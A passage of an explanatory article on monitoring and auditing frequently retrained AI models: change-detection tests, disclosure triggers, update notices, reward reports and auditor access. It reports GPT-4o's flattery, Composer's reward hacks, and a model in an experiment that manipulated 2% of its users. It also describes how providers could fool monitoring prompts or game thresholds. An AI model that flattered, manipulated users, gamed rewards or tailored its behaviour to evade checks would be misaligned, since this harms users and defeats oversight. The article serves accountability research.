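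Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but computers round numbers, which makes ties more common. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. With five such prompts and three answers to each, their method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered open models. Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.87.

Frequent testing still produces false alarms. In an idealised case with two equally likely tokens, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. It would do so on all five prompts once in 1,024 tests, or eight or nine times in a year of hourly checks. In their study of live endpoints, the researchers therefore counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

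They found such changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different one with twice as many parameters.

The earlier log-probability study covered 189 endpoints, some for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included a dated version of GPT-4o. The researchers had no independent record of actual changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details when asked, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

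*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a low-cost test for a related problem, in which an intermediary sends a customer's requests to a different model from the one it advertises.

These methods suit models that are supposed to stay fixed. They would reveal much less about a model in continuous training, where an alarm every five hours would only confirm that the company was retraining as planned. In the live study, the log-probability method compared one 24-hour window with the next, and at Cursor's pace each window would contain nearly five versions. The detectors also can't distinguish a harmless server upgrade from a new tendency to deceive.

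Neither paper tested models retrained by reinforcement learning, but both methods should detect any training that changes the relevant probabilities. The methods may miss some lightweight customisation. LoRA, a popular technique that trains a small set of added weights, was harder to detect because one step changed a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Providers can also evade the tests, for instance by recognising the monitoring prompts and answering them with an old model, or they can make monitoring more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests. OpenAI may have had an ordinary commercial reason for the change. Chatbots and code editors are even harder to monitor, because they rarely let users set the temperature or limit an answer to one token.

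### Which changes should count?

Laws and voluntary codes mostly leave companies to decide which changes are "material" or "substantial". The scorecard paper instead proposes three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty. Its numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
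| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to system prompts, filters, routing, tools or other parts around the model | Log and disclose it within a set period |

The component trigger would catch many changes that the EU's compute threshold misses. The drift trigger might have caught GPT-4o's flattery, but only if the fixed prompts included some from people looking for approval. Even then, OpenAI would have had to update its documentation but not delay the launch.

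The component list also omits the reward signal. A company could start training on thumbs-up ratings without triggering anything until the model's measured behaviour changed. Adding reward functions and data filters to the list would fix this, and would have covered the filter that led Composer to learn to make broken tool calls.

A company could game any of these triggers by training the model to behave consistently on the reference prompts while its behaviour changes elsewhere, splitting a large change into steps that each fall below the threshold, or choosing a recent version as the baseline. The scorecard's creators suggest changing the tests regularly or giving trusted outsiders private ones, but accept that this would only reduce the problem.

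As with CursorBench, each new test would need a baseline score from the last fully evaluated checkpoint. That would also defeat the tactic of splitting a change into small steps.

### Telling users without flooding them

Even a disclosed update can leave people confused. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the term for cases in which expert users can't explain why a system's current version gives a different output than the previous version did for the same input. Suppose a programmer has learned over several months that a coding assistant reliably flags unsafe database queries, but after an update it misses some. A programmer notified only that the assistant is now on version 214 won't know to start checking those queries by hand.

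Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways this can happen. The company may not have recorded the relevant information. It may have recorded it where users can't find it in time. Or users may have the information but find it too technical or too long to use, like a doctor handed update notes during an emergency.

They argue that announcing every change would make matters worse, because people would stop reading the announcements. Their framework tracks several qualities of a system and separates tolerable changes from those that need escalation. Thresholds then determine which tolerable changes are reported to particular users.

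A company might require the coding assistant to flag at least 85% of unsafe queries, and notify users whenever the rate differs by at least three points from the last one reported to them. If the rate fell from 92% to 91%, 90% and then 88.5% over three updates, the third update would trigger a notice. Security reviewers could receive examples of the missed queries, while everyone else would get one line in a changelog.

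This seems a sensible way to handle frequent updates, but someone would need to test whether users understand the notices and change what they do in response.

### Reward reports

Change detectors and update notices describe how a model behaves, but not what the company is training it to do. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers document this in a reward report, which they would keep revising as long as the system runs. The report would connect the reward function to the behaviour it produces and compare that behaviour with what the designers expected. The long-term aim is for regulators or industry bodies to use these reports when they certify systems that learn by reinforcement.

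*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) argues that reward reports are useful even for systems that don't formally use reinforcement learning, as long as they use data from their surroundings to pursue a goal their designers set. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a worked example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta designed to improve through conversations with the public.

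A report has six sections. The one below is for an invented coding assistant that its developer retrains every day.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| System details | Version 214, live since 09:00 on 3 March. Built on another company's open model. Last full assessment: version 200. |
| Optimisation intent | Goal: working code that users can maintain. Reward: +1 if an edit survives for an hour, −1 if the user reverses it, −0.5 for an invalid command. Known risks: users may keep insecure code, and the assistant may avoid difficult edits. |
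| Institutional interface | Affects programmers, their employers and the people who use their software. Complaints go to a named safety lead, who replies within five days. |
| Implementation | Trains on sessions from users who opted in. Discards sessions shorter than two minutes. Updates all weights daily. |
| Evaluation | Solves 81.2% of 1,000 fixed tasks, against 82.0% for version 200. In 20,000 test edits, 3.1% contain a security flaw, against 2.4%. |
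| System maintenance | Monthly review. Training stops for an immediate review if flaws exceed 3%. Last change to the reward: 1 March, when invalid commands began to lose points. |

The drop in solved tasks is small enough to be chance, but the rise in security flaws is too large for that and exceeds the limit, so the developer has to stop training and review the reward. The report already shows the likely cause. The assistant earns its point after an hour, but a security flaw may take months to cause trouble. A reader could also ask whether the two-minute rule discards sessions in which users gave up in frustration.

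Nobody needs to rewrite the whole report every day. Software could fill in the version number and test results, and staff would revise the rest when they changed the reward, the data or the baseline.

A reward report is harder to write when the reward comes from another large model, because no short formula describes how that model scores answers. The developer could publish pairs of answers and show which one in each pair scored higher. If the full report were public, rivals could copy a successful reward and malicious users could learn which reactions to fake. Publishing a summary and giving the complete version only to auditors would reduce both risks.

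No foundation model developer seems to publish a regularly updated reward report. The closest examples are partial and mostly describe a single point in time. Cursor published a simplified reward for Tab and described two of Composer's reward hacks. OpenAI disclosed its use of thumbs-up ratings only after the GPT-4o update went wrong. Neither company maintains a public history of its rewards with review dates and named baselines.

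Broader measures of openness don't suggest that such reports will appear soon. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers' average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. The index had added new questions and companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, so the same companies may not have become that much more secretive. But the use and impact of models after release were among the areas where companies disclosed least. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, rated even the leading companies' progress on sharing user feedback between 2025 and 2026 as only "moderate".

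### What auditors learn at each level of access

A reward report is still the company's own account, so someone has to check it. How much an auditor can check depends on the access the company grants.

| Access | What an auditor can find out | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether answers have changed, and how the model handles chosen prompts | Which version is running and why it changed |
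| Named old versions and log probabilities | How behaviour differs between versions, including small changes | What the company rewards |
| Weights of several checkpoints | How far the model has moved, and what it does without its safeguards | Whether users received those checkpoints, and what caused a change |
| Reward code, data filters and training logs | Which behaviour earned reward, and which failures the company discarded | Effects on users that nobody recorded |
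| Serving records, release decisions and staff | Which version answered a user, and whether the company followed its own rules | Whatever staff didn't write down or won't discuss |

More access to one kind of evidence doesn't make up for lacking another. An auditor with only Composer's weights could have found that it often made broken tool calls on hard tasks, but not that a data filter had removed those failures from training. An auditor with only the reward code and filters could have predicted the problem, but not how far it had developed.

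In Williams and colleagues' experiments, one model manipulated only 2% of its users, and an outsider testing it with ordinary prompts would probably have missed this. Training logs would have made the manipulation easier to find, because an auditor could have grouped conversations by type of user and looked for unusually high rewards. With the model's weights, the auditor could then have rerun those conversations, changing one detail at a time. Because user conversations are sensitive, auditors would have to do this work on secure systems with identifying details removed.

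*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to confidential information. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" range from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. Auditors would also examine internal use of models, information security and how the company makes safety decisions.

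The annual audits that Illinois will require and the embedded projects at OpenAI, which last weeks or months, are closer to the lower end of that scale. A model retrained every few hours needs auditing nearer the top, but the auditor wouldn't have to test every version. It could continuously monitor the release log, the reward code and a few measures of behaviour, and fully test a checkpoint when any of these changed unexpectedly. It should also test some checkpoints at random, because a company that knew what triggered a full test could train its model to stay just below the threshold.
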